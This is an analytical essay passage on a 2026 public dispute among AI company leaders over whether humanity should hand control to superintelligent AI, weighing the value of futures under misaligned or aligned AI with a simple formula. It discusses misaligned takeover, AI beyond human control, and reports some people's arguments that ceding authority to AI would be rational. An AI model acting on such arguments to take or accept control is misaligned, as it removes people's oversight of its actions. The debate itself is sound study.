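In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

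These employees reportedly favour a handover that people would choose because they trusted the AI's goals, not a misaligned takeover. Someone could therefore value such a future very highly and still set r at zero.

Some statements in the dispute are only predictions and don't imply a value for r. One is the belief that machines will replace humans as the main force in society, which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Another is Elon Musk's remark that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

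Other people do make claims about value. Mills attributes to Amodei and others the argument that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use if they are safer. The comparison implies that AI decisions could be better for people, at least where everyone agrees on the goal, but it doesn't show whether AIs would choose better goals for a civilisation.

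*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't want this but considers it much better than everyone dying, which puts it well above zero on the scale used for r. Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only if people were satisfied that it was "fully aligned", which excludes the misaligned AIs that r is about.

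Two of Teslo's examples come closer to a claim about r. Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). The writer Ginevra Lily Davis suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Neither Musk nor Davis makes the value of the future depend on people staying in control. But they don't consider what the successors might want, so we can't tell from these remarks what they would think of AIs that filled space with machinery that feels nothing.

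Most of the company leaders' objections to a handover are about control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that offering a cure for cancer in return for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Altman could mean that control is worth more than the cure, or that the public would never accept the bargain. On either reading, he does not say how well the AI would run things.

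*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that Amodei replied by comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Before the dispute, he had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. These arguments are about legitimacy, and they would apply even if an AI government produced excellent results.

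Someone who values self-determination could include it in r. If a future under misaligned AI would be as good as shared human control in every other way, and the loss of self-determination counted for 0.3, r would be 0.7. But Amodei wrote that society should "never" sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, which sounds more like a rule than a loss to weigh against benefits. A person who holds such a rule would oppose a takeover whatever the value of r, but could not use the rule to decide how to divide money between alignment and pandemics.

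*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. For these tasks, he does weigh benefits against harms, such as lives saved against jobs lost. Neither position requires a view about the long-run value of an AI civilisation.

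OpenAI's commitment of 30 November is harder to classify. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. What this preference implies about r depends on how valuable a future without superintelligence would be. If that future were worth only 0.2 on the scale used for r, the preference would suggest that a future outside human control is worth less than 0.2, but if it were worth 0.9, an AI-run future could still be very valuable.

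The wording of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that Altman and Brockman also value control for its own sake. They name human empowerment and control as their core belief. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes a passage warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were far beyond our understanding. If Altman and Brockman's only concern were that AIs might have bad goals, perfect alignment would remove it.

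Public statements by competing executives are also weak evidence of what they believe. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing decisions to AI is feeding a public backlash. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's own essays support the view he rejects. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one observer's guess, and even if it is right, it only covers a handover to trusted AIs.

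The dispute matters for alignment because it bears on what would happen instead of a misaligned takeover. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that AI companies have no stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. The alignment researcher Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs can help people monitor and contain other AIs, but Mowshowitz doubts that this amounts to a plan.

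If Mowshowitz is right and companies build superintelligence anyway, successful alignment would usually lead to a handover rather than shared human control. The gain from preventing a takeover would then be e(v − r), where v is the value of a future run by aligned AIs. Two people who agree completely about misaligned AI, and both set r at 0.1, could still differ almost fourfold on this gain. Someone who shares Alexander's hopes and sets v at 1.2 would put it at 1.1e. Someone who thinks a handover would destroy most of what makes human life worthwhile, and sets v at 0.4, would put it at 0.3e.
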